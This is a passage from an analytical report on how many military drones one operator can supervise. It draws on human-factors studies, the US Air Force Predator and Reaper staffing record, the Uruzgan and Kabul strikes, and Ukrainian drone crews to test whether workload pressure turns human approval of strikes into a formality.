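Mary Cummings, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Stephanie Guerlain also tested 42 US Navy personnel on controlling Tomahawk cruise missiles. The participants monitored 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, their awareness of the situation and their performance on three measures fell significantly. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that 70% utilisation was a valid threshold for predicting such a decline.

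Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared this result with others by extracting the largest number of vehicles that operators controlled effectively in each study. The numbers rose with the amount of work that the machine took over:

| What the operator still had to do | Vehicles per operator |
|---|---|
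| Navigate and run the mission, with an autopilot keeping the aircraft stable | 1 |
| The same, with automated help for either navigation or the mission | 2 |
| Supervise partly automated navigation, and choose or approve the mission actions that software proposed | 4–5 |
| Redirect vehicles that flew and navigated by themselves | 8–12 |

The reviewers classified the missile operators as still working by consent when they redirected their weapons, with only flying and navigation handed over completely. This suggests that one person can direct a dozen weapons and still approve what each of them does, which counts against a simple version of the hollowing argument. But a cruise missile in flight is an easy case, because it travels fast in one direction and leaves little room for human decisions beyond its overall goal. A drone that searches an area for hours could raise many more questions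 for its operator. The reviewers also assigned the levels of automation afterwards, to studies that had not set out to test them.

The comparison between consent and exception is less clear. According to the same review, Ruff and colleagues found in experiments published in 2002 and 2004 that people handling up to four simulated aircraft had the best performance, the best situational awareness and the most trust in the system under consent. But the review also cites work in which operators did better with exception when they had to schedule and carry out many tasks. Under consent the operator must approve every action, so performance can drop sharply as the workload grows.

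Both findings can be right, and together they are awkward for defenders of existing rules. Consent seems to work best when each operator has few vehicles and to become a bottleneck when each has many. The case for switching to exception is therefore strongest when operators have the most vehicles and the least time to veto.

Dunlap's 2006 study, which the review also summarises, bears most directly on nominal control. Operators received proposals from simulated unmanned combat aircraft and could accept them, reject them or substitute their own plan. Dunlap tested groups of four, six and eight aircraft and settled on four for the final design. Operators had slipped into "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and with more automation they attacked more non-targets, although on paper a person had approved each plan. The review gives the direction of the effect but not its size,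 so Dunlap's result shows that approval can become automatic but not how often.

The best number of vehicles for one operator can be lower than the maximum the operator can handle. Another study in the review combined data from human operators with a mathematical search for the best fleet size. It found that two to four combat aircraft worked best and that performance became significantly worse beyond about five. The study measured performance by cost, including fuel, missed targets and delays. The review does not list a strike on the wrong target among those costs.

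Cummings took part in much of this research, including the review and at least one of the studies behind the 70% threshold. The sources are therefore less independent of one another than they look, though that does not make the threshold wrong.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The boldest result comes from OFFSET, a field programme that the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran between 2017 and 2021. Teams sent swarms of small robots through mock towns on military training grounds. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

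They belonged to one of the teams and studied its two trained commanders at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commanders could not see the robots directly. Each wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) puts the team's whole fleet at 183 vehicles, 44 on the ground and 139 in the air, instead of the 250 the team had planned.

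Adams and her colleagues estimated the commanders' workload from measurements of mental effort, speech, hearing and physical activity, and from a model of visual load. The estimates indicated overload in 3.2% of 12,181 cases, yet the researchers write in the abstract that the commanders frequently crossed the overload threshold. Both can be true if the commanders had many short peaks in workload. Short peaks may be harmless in a search of empty buildings, but they are more worrying if a commander has to approve a strike during one.

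The commander could manage a hundred robots because, as in the situation described earlier, one decision covered many vehicles. In an Oregon State University release, Adams compared the job to that of an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it. The commander might order the swarm to survey a building, and software would pick suitable robots nearby, which then found their own way. The team had also written the mission plan in advance and refined it in simulation. This example shows that the principle can work outside a laboratory.

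It is much weaker evidence about lethal force. Printed tags stood in for enemy fighters, civilians and bombs, and robots dealt with the hostile tags over Bluetooth. A robot's camera read each tag and a look-up table identified what it represented, so nobody had to judge whether a person was a fighter.

The figure of one person to a hundred robots also leaves people out, so a defence ministry that used it to set staffing would be counting only one of several human roles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another group working on OFFSET divided the human side into five roles. The swarm commander set objectives and changed the plan but did not command the swarm directly. The other roles were a swarm operator, an engineer who looked after the swarm's health, a field operations officer, and support staff who helped deploy and maintain the vehicles.

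*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) examines what happens when the number of robots changes, which the fan-out formula leaves out. Military fleets would change size constantly, as vehicles crash or lose contact, or when one operator has to take over a colleague's drones. An operator who handles ten drones comfortably may cope badly when another ten arrive in the middle of an attack, even if twenty would have been manageable with preparation.

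### When too little happens

Besides overload, Cummings and Mitchell point out that people lose track of a situation when they have too little to do, because they become bored and complacent. Noticing a problem can then take anywhere from seconds to minutes. At the illustrative rate used above, an operator with one drone has nothing to check 90% of the time.

This gives planners a defensible reason to raise the ratio, since an operator with four drones might stay more alert than one watching a single empty road. The simulator experiment does not test that idea properly, because its half-hour sessions were too short to reproduce the tedium of a long watch. Within those sessions, though, the busier people did worse, with unnoticed problems making up 72% of all waiting time in the harder session and 63% in the easier one.

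Boredom also affects approval when the software is nearly always right. At the illustrative rate, an operator with seven drones checks 14 possible targets an hour, or 112 in an eight-hour shift. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, the operator has to find about one error among them. Someone who approved everything without looking would be right 111 times out of 112 and would have little reason to notice anything wrong. If the software's error rate fell to one in a thousand, the operator would see an error about once every nine shifts.

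A supporter of autonomous weapons could reply that reducing mistaken strikes matters, not who prevents them. That is a fair argument for better software, but a supporter who makes it accepts that the person approving the strikes contributes little, and the rules rely on that person's judgment.

Boredom and overload can also occur in the same shift. Suppose an operator's seven drones report 21 possible targets in one hour and nothing in the other seven hours of the shift. The checks take 63 minutes, so utilisation averages 13% over the shift but reaches 105% in the busy hour. An official who looked at the average might well conclude that the operator could take on more drones, and a staffing study that recorded only averages would support that conclusion.

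### What the experiments leave out

Almost all of these experiments measure whether people completed a task, recording delays, missed targets and workload. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues complain that many of the studies they reviewed had no measurable standard and relied on experts who watched the operators and judged their performance acceptable. Dunlap's count of attacks on things that were not targets is a rare exception. A figure such as "twelve missiles per operator" is therefore the number an operator could keep busy, because nobody had assessed whether a careful officer would have approved each strike.

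The participants also had nothing serious to lose. Cummings and Mitchell paid theirs $10 an hour and offered $50 for the best performance. An operator in a war knows that a wrong approval may kill a family and lead to an investigation, which should make them slower and lower the fan-out. They also know that a wrong refusal may get soldiers on their own side killed, which should make them quicker to approve. Simulator experiments can't show which effect is stronger, and the answer probably differs between a surveillance flight and a unit under attack.

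The simulations also left out factors that could raise or lower the number of vehicles one operator can handle. Most used identical vehicles and an operator working alone. Mixed fleets would probably be harder to manage, while a larger team could do some of the operator's checking. In most scenarios the enemy followed a script. A real enemy would learn to send many decoys, which would make possible targets appear faster at the worst moment.

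The test with planted errors described earlier still needs to be run over full-length shifts with different numbers of drones. Researchers would count both the unlawful strikes that operators approved and the lawful ones that they refused. The results would show how wrongful approvals change with the number of drones per operator, which a military could use to set and defend a limit. Dunlap came closest, but the increase in mistaken attacks reported in the review came with higher levels of automation, not with more aircraft.

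## What the US Air Force's Predator and Reaper record shows

The US Air Force has tried for two decades to have one pilot fly several armed drones, so its record is a real-world test of whether a shortage of people leads to each operator controlling more aircraft. The drones are the MQ-1 Predator and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, propeller-driven aircraft that can watch an area for most of a day and fire missiles. Crews in the United States fly them by satellite. Demand for them grew very quickly, pilots were scarce, and the service's top officer wanted each pilot to fly more of them. Even so, each crew normally continued to fly only one aircraft.

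### Who works on one aircraft

Three people usually run a mission. The pilot, an officer, controls the aircraft and commands the mission. A sensor operator beside the pilot works the cameras and the laser that guides the missiles. A mission intelligence coordinator handles much of the communication between the crew and intelligence analysts. The U.S. Air Force explained in its 2009 Flight Plan for drones that it had added the coordinator because crews had more and more information to combine.

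Many more people work out of sight. The Flight Plan estimated how many the Air Force would need for 50 continuous Predator and Reaper patrols, a few patrols by the larger Global Hawk surveillance drone, and some units with small drones:

| Role | People needed (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Pilots | 1,650 |
| Sensor operators | 1,440 |
| Mission intelligence coordinators | 900 |
| Analysts and others who process and distribute the intelligence | 5,300 |
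| Maintainers | 5,500 |
| Small-drone operators | 680 |

Pilots made up about a tenth of this workforce, while analysts and maintainers made up 70%. The list does not include the military lawyers who advise commanders on strikes. Contractors did much of the maintenance, partly because they do not count towards end strength.

The Air Force calls continuous coverage of one area by one aircraft at a time an orbit. Only one pilot is at the controls at any moment, but an orbit runs 168 hours a week, so Air Force planners assumed ten pilots for each. That gives each pilot about 17 hours a week at the controls, with the rest of the week for briefings, training, other duties and leave.

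A force that is short of pilots can give each pilot more aircraft to control at once, or it can put fewer pilots on each orbit, which lengthens their hours but leaves the operator-to-vehicle ratio unchanged. The Air Force planned to do the first but ended up doing the second.

### A plan to halve the number of pilots

The Air Force first had one pilot fly two Predators at once on 12 September 2005, over southern Nevada, and four at once two days later, according to the US Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strike Predators Now Fly in Fours* reports that the pilot could attack with one aircraft while the other three circled. Each Predator kept its own sensor operator, so five people controlled the four aircraft.

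Almost four years later, one crew per Predator was still the norm. General Norton Schwartz, then the Air Force chief of staff, called this "a very Neanderthal way of operating" and said having one crew fly several was achievable, according to an Air Force Times article carried in SatNews' *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants* (2009).

Colonel Eric Mathewson, who worked on the Air Force's drone task force, calculated what the change would save. Mathewson (2009), in *AF UAS Flight Plan 2009-2047*, a set of briefing slides, compared three ways of keeping 50 Reaper orbits going:

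| Arrangement | Pilots on orbits | Other pilots | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot per aircraft | 500 | 70, flying aircraft to and from their areas | 570 | – |
| One pilot for two orbits, plus one aircraft in transit | 250 | 0 | 250 | 56% |
| The same for 25 orbits, with the other 25 automated | 125 | 25, monitoring the automated missions | 150 | 74% |

Mathewson labelled the last saving 64%, but 150 pilots is 74% fewer than 570.

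In the second row, each control station keeps ten pilots but covers two orbits instead of one. Each pilot would spend as many hours in the seat as before but have twice as many places to watch. Mathewson illustrated the principle with a container port, where automation had cut staffing from four operators per crane to one operator per six cranes. The comparison makes the savings look easier to achieve than they are, because moving containers is much more predictable than judging what strangers are doing on a road.

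The reduction in staff was also small. It came to 320 pilots, about a fifth of the pilots in the Flight Plan's estimate and 2% of the total workforce. Multi-aircraft control did not reduce the number of analysts or maintainers.

The Flight Plan made a narrower claim than the slides. It projected that multi-aircraft control would cut the number of operators needed for transit flights by up to 40% and might provide extra capacity for "specific benign missions". It scheduled improved control stations for September 2010, the end of the fiscal year. When special operations crews flew several Reapers at once in December 2023, it was again a demonstration, and the command still described one aircraft per crew as the historical standard.

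### What kept the ratio down

No rule on human control prevented one pilot from flying several aircraft. The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, three years after Mathewson's projections, and it would not have required senior review for a pilot who flew four Predators and personally chose every target. The Flight Plan treated legal and ethical questions as an obstacle only to letting machines make lethal decisions. It described multi-aircraft control as possible with the technology of the time, with a person in the loop.

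Accidents are also a weak explanation for why the Air Force did not give each pilot more aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported on a Predator that crashed into Afghan mountains in 2009 while a pilot in the war zone and a pilot in the United States were handing over control. Investigators blamed "channelized attention", meaning the operators had fixed on one thing and lost track of the rest. Multi-aircraft control would have meant more handovers, since a pilot who becomes busy with one aircraft has to pass the others to somebody else. But this crash involved one aircraft flown in the ordinary way, so it cannot be the reason.

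Workload explains more. In *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, a thesis at the Air Force's graduate school, McGrogan and Schneider (2011) built a computer model of a Predator pilot's tasks and checked it with pilots of the North Dakota Air National Guard. The model adds up the demands that simultaneous tasks make on sight, hearing, thought and movement, with a penalty where tasks compete. They used the pilots' accounts to set 60 as the score above which performance may suffer over long periods.

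They also cite a companion study, which they ran in parallel, of how many pilots each ratio would save. Together the results look like this:

| Aircraft per pilot | Pilots saved | Modelled workload when nothing much is happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | Low: below 25 for 91% of the time |
| 3 | About 60% | Conflicts between tasks build up rapidly |
| 4 | 67% | Above 60 for 21% of the time |

Most of the saving comes from having each pilot fly two aircraft instead of one, which pilots can manage. Going from three to four saves only another 7 percentage points and leaves the pilot overloaded for a fifth of a quiet shift. On cost alone, planners would have had a modest reason to go beyond two.

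The quiet shift is the favourable case. When the model included events such as a strike or an emergency, the score regularly passed 100, a workload McGrogan and Schneider called unmanageable. The model exaggerates the load by assuming that pilots do not postpone or drop tasks when they get busy, which real pilots would do. But it also understates the load by assuming that the sensor operators, intelligence coordinators and satellite links worked perfectly, except in a simulated emergency.

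The savings depend heavily on how much of the flying is quiet, because a pilot carrying out a strike must give up the other aircraft. If a share *b* of flying time is quiet and a pilot can handle *n* aircraft during it, the force needs (1 − *b*) + *b*/*n* times as many pilots as before. With *b* at 90%, the formula gives savings of 45%, 60% and 67.5% for two, three and four aircraft, almost exactly the figures in the companion study. If only half the flying is quiet, the savings fall to 25% for two aircraft and 37.5% for four.

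Even those figures are optimistic, because they assume that a spare pilot is available the moment one aircraft needs full attention. The prototype control station had a second seat for an on-call pilot, but keeping a pilot there reduces the staffing savings, and one spare may not be enough if two aircraft become busy at once.

Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan often did not treat the flying as quiet. They used Predators to follow particular people and watch over troops, and the Air Force still lists similar missions for the Reaper. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) describes the aircraft as used mainly against high-value targets and suited to "fleeting" ones. A commander who wants an orbit because something important may happen there at any time is poorly served by half of a pilot's attention.

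The most likely explanation is therefore workload combined with commanders' demand for close attention to each target. The evidence is circumstantial, since it rests on a model and on what the missions required. But this explanation fits the pattern better than a rule or a run of crashes does, and it also accounts for the Air Force's success in test flights, where no one had to handle unexpected events on four screens at once.

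The first two steps of the hollowing argument held, because pilots were scarce and the Air Force wanted far more aircraft in the air. McGrogan and Schneider write that demand without a matching increase in pilots prompted the proposals for multi-aircraft control. The third step, in which each operator gets more vehicles, did not follow. The nature of the mission, rather than the rules on human control, kept the ratio of vehicles to operators down. The mission required people to study a particular person or place. A mission without that requirement, such as an attack on ships or air defences, would not limit the ratio in the same way.

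### Where the shortage went

The Air Force was constrained by a lack of pilots in these years, not a lack of money. Predator patrols had grown by more than 520% since 2001, and emergency war funding outside the regular budget paid for much of the increase. The number of pilots did not grow as fast, and the pilot shortage of 2014 to 2017 left fewer crews for each patrol.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined drone crew staffing in 2014. The Air Force had calculated its preferred number of crews per orbit in 2008 but left out some of the units' tasks, and officials told the auditors that the number was too low. The Air Force had not updated the number and was operating below even that. It had set no minimum, although its own guidance warned that too few crews reduce combat capability and harm flight safety. The auditors also found that heavy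 workloads cut into pilots' training and their lives outside work.

In a memo the following year, General Herbert Carlisle, the head of Air Combat Command, wrote that he wanted ten crews per orbit, or 8.5 in an emergency, but had fewer than eight, according to The Verge Today. A drop from ten crews to eight raises each pilot's flying time from about 17 hours a week to 21. The Air Force also took drone operators out of its training schools to keep the orbits going, which left the schools short of staff and slowed the supply of new pilots.

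Carlisle's figure of 8.5 looked like a minimum, but the force was already below it when he wrote. A commander could see the shortfall, but that did not reduce the number of orbits. A minimum protects judgment only if some flights have to stop when the force can't meet it.

Byrnes, writing for the Air Force's Air University, surveyed 114 pilots and sensor operators to find out why so many trained people were leaving. He had no comparison group of other aircrew, and some of the answers were emotional, so the survey describes grievances better than it measures them. The strain has not gone away. At a 2026 competition for Reaper crews, a sensor operator called round-the-clock operations "very draining on the psyche", according to Creech Air Force Base's *Reaper Smoke 2026 draws dozens of total and joint force RPA crews*.

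Long hours can weaken operators' judgment even when the operator-to-vehicle ratio stays the same. An inspector who counted aircraft per crew in 2015 would have found the same 1:1 ratio as in 2009, though crews were working longer and training less. A staffing rule would have to cover working hours as well as the ratio to catch this.

### Uruzgan and Kabul

Two strikes that killed civilians show that a full crew, or several, can still get the decision wrong.

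On 21 February 2010 a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in southern Afghanistan for more than three hours. A US special forces team was working with Afghan soldiers some miles away, and its commander believed the vehicles carried Taliban fighters preparing to attack. He approved a strike, and US helicopters fired on the convoy. The passengers were civilians, and a US military investigation led by Major General Timothy McHale put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 wounded.

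Analysts at a base in Florida watched the same video as the crew and sent typed assessments that included reports of children. The crew doubted these reports and passed on a weaker version to the commander on the ground. McHale blamed "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting by the Predator crew, as well as command posts that had information showing the convoy was no threat but failed to give it to the commander.

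The Kabul strike took place on 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal and three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members at the airport. US forces suspected that the driver of a white Toyota was preparing another bombing. They used as many as six Reapers to follow him for about eight hours, and fired a missile when he drove into a courtyard. The strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

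Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and found execution errors combined with confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for an existing belief) and communication breakdowns. A child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch. Said added that the child was easy to miss in real time unless a viewer was looking for one.

Neither crew was short of time in the way the hollowing argument predicts. The Nevada crew had more than three hours to watch three vehicles, and in Kabul several aircraft tracked a single car for most of a day. The failure in both cases was one of information. The people at the controls had a theory about what they were watching, and evidence against it either did not reach the person deciding or did not register.

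This gives supporters of automation an argument. If a large team can convince itself of something false, software that flags a possible child regardless of what the crew expects might do better than extra people. Such software could help, but in Uruzgan the analysts in Florida were right about the children, and a smaller staff might have had nobody to raise the doubt. Said's remedy for Kabul also relied on people, a separate group that would challenge the assumptions of the team preparing a strike.

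### Who was held responsible

After the Uruzgan strike, General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and gave two lower-ranking ones milder letters of admonishment. He also asked the Air Force to investigate the Predator crew. In December 2021 the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his senior commanders' recommendation to discipline nobody for the Kabul strike. Said had found no violation of law, including the law of war.

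The decision not to punish anyone for the Kabul strike is defensible, because the law of war does not make every honest mistake a crime and punishing good-faith errors could lead later crews to hide theirs. But that decision weakens the claim that liability keeps staffing above some minimum. If an honest error after eight hours of observation carries no penalty, one made after twenty seconds probably carries none either, as long as the operator followed the procedure.

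The Uruzgan reprimands went to officers involved in the operation. Staffing was not the fault in either case, so neither tested whether anyone would be blamed for the number of people on duty. These two precedents give officials who would set a ratio of one operator to ten drones little reason to worry about being blamed.

### The return of multi-aircraft control

Air Force Special Operations Command (AFSOC), which flies its own Reapers, revived the idea. On 6 December 2023, one pilot and one sensor operator at Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico flew three Reapers at once for about 30 minutes, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Other crews launched and landed the aircraft from the usual control stations. In between, the test crew moved the aircraft's circling patterns, made them climb and descend, and worked their sensors as they would on a simple surveillance mission, but did not practise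 a strike.

The trial lasted half an hour and was easy by design, but it went further than the 2005 flights in one respect, because the three aircraft shared a single sensor operator:

| Arrangement | Aircraft | Pilots and sensor operators | People per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard crew | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2005 test | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 2023 trial | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |

In the 2005 test, someone was watching every camera at all times. When one sensor operator covers three aircraft, at least two cameras lack anyone's full attention at any moment unless the pilot or software takes over. This matters more for decisions about lethal force than the number of aircraft the pilot steers, because those decisions are based on the sensor operator's pictures.

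Six days later the same wing launched two small drones from a Reaper in flight and added a crew member to control them.

AFSOC was partly trying to reduce staffing. Its then commander, Lieutenant General Tony Bauernfeind, complained that one Reaper orbit took more than 150 airmen to sustain, which "doesn't seem too unmanned to me". But its larger aim was to prepare for a war against a country such as China, in which Reapers would act as mobile control centres for networks of smaller drones. The plan has five phases. It starts with lighter control stations, then moves to single crews that fly several Reapers, then several types of drone, then formations run from improvised sites. In the last phase, new units would combine drones with ground troops and with cyber and space operators.

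Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SOCOM Cuts Back on Skyraider, Wants 100 Small Drones* reports that US Special Operations Command, AFSOC's parent, asked for $75.8 million for the Reaper in fiscal 2027, triple its 2026 funding. Almost all of the increase was for this plan. Nearly $48 million would buy 103 small drones, 16 pods to carry and launch them, and five control interfaces. The command has not said clearly how many small drones it wants for each Reaper. Army Recognition describes the intended change as a move from several operators on one Reaper to a few operators managing many drones through a network.

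Combat has also strengthened the case for cheaper aircraft. In the war with Iran, Reapers destroyed hundreds of targets, according to the AFSOC commander, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, while Iran reportedly destroyed about 24 Reapers. Aviation Week's *MQ-9 Replacement Opens Door To Futuristic Air War Concept* describes the Air Force's idea for a successor as swarms of aircraft that are cheap enough to lose and fire long-range missiles. Watching one person closely, which did much to keep the ratio down, would matter less to such a force.

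Air Force officials have said that a person would still approve each strike. Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed drone capabilities for the service, wanted one pilot in charge of a fleet of small, largely autonomous drones but said that a human would still decide on airstrikes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Even if the Air Force keeps that promise, the human's control could be nominal.

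Automation is also reaching the people who support the crew. In Military Times' *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (2026), Conley said a small team used AI tools during the Iran war to strip secret intelligence down to a lower classification and send it to cockpits and ground stations. The job had taken people 20 to 30 minutes and now took two or three seconds, with "humans on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time". He said the tool had saved many aircraft by warning crews of threats. Similar tools help analysts review drone video in seconds rather than hours.

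As Conley described them, neither tool selects targets. But analysts watching drone video saw the children in Uruzgan, and the Air Force could sharply cut the number of analysts without changing how many aircraft each pilot flies.

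## What the drone war in Ukraine shows about crews and approvals

The US Air Force dealt with its shortage of drone pilots by working them harder, and each crew still flew one aircraft. Ukraine is short of soldiers in general, uses up cheap drones in huge numbers and fights an enemy that jams their radio links. These conditions are much closer to the war the Pentagon is now buying drones for. But the evidence from Ukraine is less reliable, because most of it comes from drone makers and officials of a country at war.

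### Several people for one small drone

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers using its camera feed, usually straight into the target. One pilot controls one FPV with support from a small team, according to *The Future of Drones in Ukraine*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. In Kyiv Post's *World’s Best Combat Drone Pilots*, an officer commanding a drone section describes the basic team as a pilot, a spotter and a technician.

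The drone maker RSI Europe also describes three roles in a drone crew. An explosives engineer prepares the warhead. A navigator leads the team, takes target data from the command post and guides the pilot with directions such as "behind the building". The pilot may never see the target directly. If a force cut this team to one person, it would lose the navigator, who knows what the target is, even though the operator-to-vehicle ratio would still be 1:1.

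National totals roughly fit a team of this size. Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* reports about 80,000 people in Ukraine's drone programme, including an estimated 25,000 to 40,000 combat pilots. That is about two to three people per pilot, counting the pilot.

Heavy bomber drones, which drop munitions and fly home, have needed about as many people. A group of three conventionally has a crew of nine, according to Swarmer, a Ukrainian company that sells software to reduce that number. Long-range drones on one-way attacks need people mainly before launch. Some of Ukraine's can reportedly navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025), so nobody has to steer them. Reliable figures for their launch crews are scarce.

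### Operation Spiderweb

Ukraine's best-known drone attack involved many people. On 1 June 2025 the country's security service, the SBU, sent 117 first-person-view (FPV) drones against four Russian air bases from trucks parked a few miles away. The SBU claims in *June 1, 2025* that it destroyed 41 aircraft.

Vasyl Malyuk, who headed the SBU, told journalists that he gathered the agency's best operators in the control room at five in the morning, took away their phones and gave each a particular aircraft to hit (Interfax-Ukraine, *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'*, 2025). Each had a terrain model showing the route. They had trained for months, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Forces News summarises.

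Malyuk did not say how many operators there were. He needed 117 pilots if all 117 drones flew at once with one pilot each, but a smaller group could have flown several drones in turn if they left in waves.

The SBU said some drones lost their signal, continued along a preplanned route "using artificial intelligence" and detonated on reaching the designated target. Janes, a defence intelligence publisher, thinks operators probably took manual control near the aircraft. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the footage suggests that an open-source autopilot flew the drones between set points before pilots took over. The drones moved at about 10 metres per second, although the airframe can reach 40, and one landed on a wing. Both details fit a person steering over a slow connection.

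Only the SBU's word supports the claim about the drones that lost contact, because a drone without a link could not have sent footage. Even if the claim is true, people had chosen the aircraft in advance, and a parked bomber is unlikely to turn out to be something else. On the SBU's account, the software took over the steering. Just Security describes the drones as able to identify and prioritise targets by computer vision, in which case the software would also have made part of the choice of targets.

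### Swarms of three

Swarmer's software coordinates drones from different makers. Its founder, Serhii Kupriienko, told Defense One (2025) that it cuts a mission's crew from nine people to three: a navigator, a mission planner and a drone operator. For a typical group of three drones, that is one person per drone instead of three. An ordinary FPV team also has three people.

One drone scouts, and the other two carry up to 25 small bombs each. The software plots a route and works out which bomber attacks first and when it releases its load.

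It is less clear what the operator approves. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, relays Kupriienko's account that the operator marks out a search area and commands the drones to attack once the target is located. He may mean that the operator gives the order after seeing the target, which is supervision by consent, or that the operator orders an attack in advance on whatever the drones find, in which case the software selects the target.

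*Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, supports the first reading. It reports that the operator orders strikes on targets marked in the scout's video and can abort the mission. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that the company also says humans approve strikes. But one approval can cover several attacks. Forces News' *AI powered swarms pick their own targets* reports that after a person approves a strike, each drone in the first wave finds its target independently.

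Sources also disagree about whether the operator can step in later. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter, argues that a person can intervene with one drone, but with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible". That claim is compatible with an abort command if the operator can recall the whole group but cannot follow each drone closely enough to correct it.

A typical combat group using Swarmer's software had three drones, though the company designed the software for up to 690, had tested it with 25 and was preparing a test with 100. The 690 figure was a limit on simultaneous connections, according to another article in Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

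Kupriienko claimed more than 70,000 operations in September 2025. By February 2026 Swarmer claimed over 100,000 combat missions in a filing for investors, according to Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Registration Filing summary* (2026). Neither figure shows how many missions involved more than one drone. Swarmer's revenue in 2025 was $309,920, slightly less than the year before, and nearly all of it came from one customer. With that income, Swarmer is probably not supplying swarms to a whole army, although it may have provided the software cheaply to test it in combat.

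Outside assessments also suggest limited use of drone swarms. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, concludes that neither side has used swarms on any meaningful scale in Ukraine. In Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), Artem Veselov calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war, because people routinely apply it to large Russian raids.

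### What the shortage of soldiers has changed

Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian bomber unit, is the clearest case of a manpower shortage increasing the number of drones per pilot. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*, published in August 2026, gives saving manpower as the reason for the change. Targets can be 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch point, more than 25 minutes' flight each way, and a mass raid used to need a pilot for every drone. With route-planning software, one pilot can now handle up to five bombers, connecting to each for a few minutes to line up its strike.

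One pilot can handle several bombers if each needs the pilot's attention for only a small part of its flight. Suppose that a strike takes 4 minutes of the pilot's time and the flight out and back takes 50. Five bombers then keep the pilot busy for 20 minutes in every 54, or 37% of the time, well below the 70% at which performance tends to fall, and each strike still gets its 4 minutes. But if all five bombers arrived together, the last would wait 16 minutes near Russian positions, and the pilot would be tempted to hurry. The unit can avoid this by staggering the launches.

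So each pilot at Lasar's Group has more vehicles, which is the third step of the hollowing argument. The fourth step, less time for each decision, does not necessarily follow, because the software took over travel that involved no decision to strike.

Ukraine is extending the method to supply flights. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), dated 6 November, describes an assault battalion whose operators mark an area on a map, let the software plan routes for the whole group of drones, and take manual control only in the last minutes. The battalion's cargo deliveries doubled within a month. The ministry did not say how many drones each operator controls. Delivering food involves no decision to kill, but the same interface could control bomber drones.

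Elsewhere the ratio of operators to drones seems to have changed little. RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 guest commentary by Richard Drake, describes most of the cheap drones in use as still having one operator each. Drake argues for letting one person control many drones, so he has a reason to stress this limit. But his description fits the other accounts of FPV teams, and it suggests that more than four years of full-scale war have changed the ratio less than we would expect if the hollowing argument were right.

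Soldiers want to run more drones each. Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer, says troops ask how one person could control several robots, according to a Business Insider report relayed in Focus' *Тотальная война дронов*. This demand comes from operators, whereas the argument that budget pressure will hollow out human control usually assumes that a budget office imposes more drones per operator.

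Budget pressure may instead favor keeping human pilots. Andrii Chulyk, who runs the Ukrainian firm Sine Engineering, estimated that an FPV able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000. A piloted night FPV that can lock on to a target costs about $700. At ten flights a day, the swarm drones would cost at least $13,000 a day more, probably far more than the pay of the team they replaced, so a government short of money but not of people would keep the pilots.

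Sine Engineering also argues that one automated drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on hard missions, which could reverse the calculation. The company sells the modules that make drones autonomous, so buyers should treat the claim as advertising until a unit publishes its own results. Yevhen Lesin of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade warned that automating launches from ground robots increases the number of people needed, according to Euromaidan Press, citing the defence outlet Oboronka.

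### Jamming as a rival explanation

Jamming also gives armies a reason to automate attacks, apart from the cost of operators. Most small drones depend on a radio link, and an enemy who jams it can make them miss. Software can complete the attack without that link.

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes how the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood, follows a target. The operator chooses an object on the screen and locks on to it. Onboard software then tracks the moving, high-contrast shape and corrects the course, and the drone continues the attack even if the link to the operator breaks. CSIS reports that this feature is standard on every mass-produced version. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one model in September 2025 alone, so the feature is well past the experimental stage.

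A person still selects the target, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the American definition. But nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost. The software also doesn't classify what it is following, so it could not detect that the target was an ambulance.

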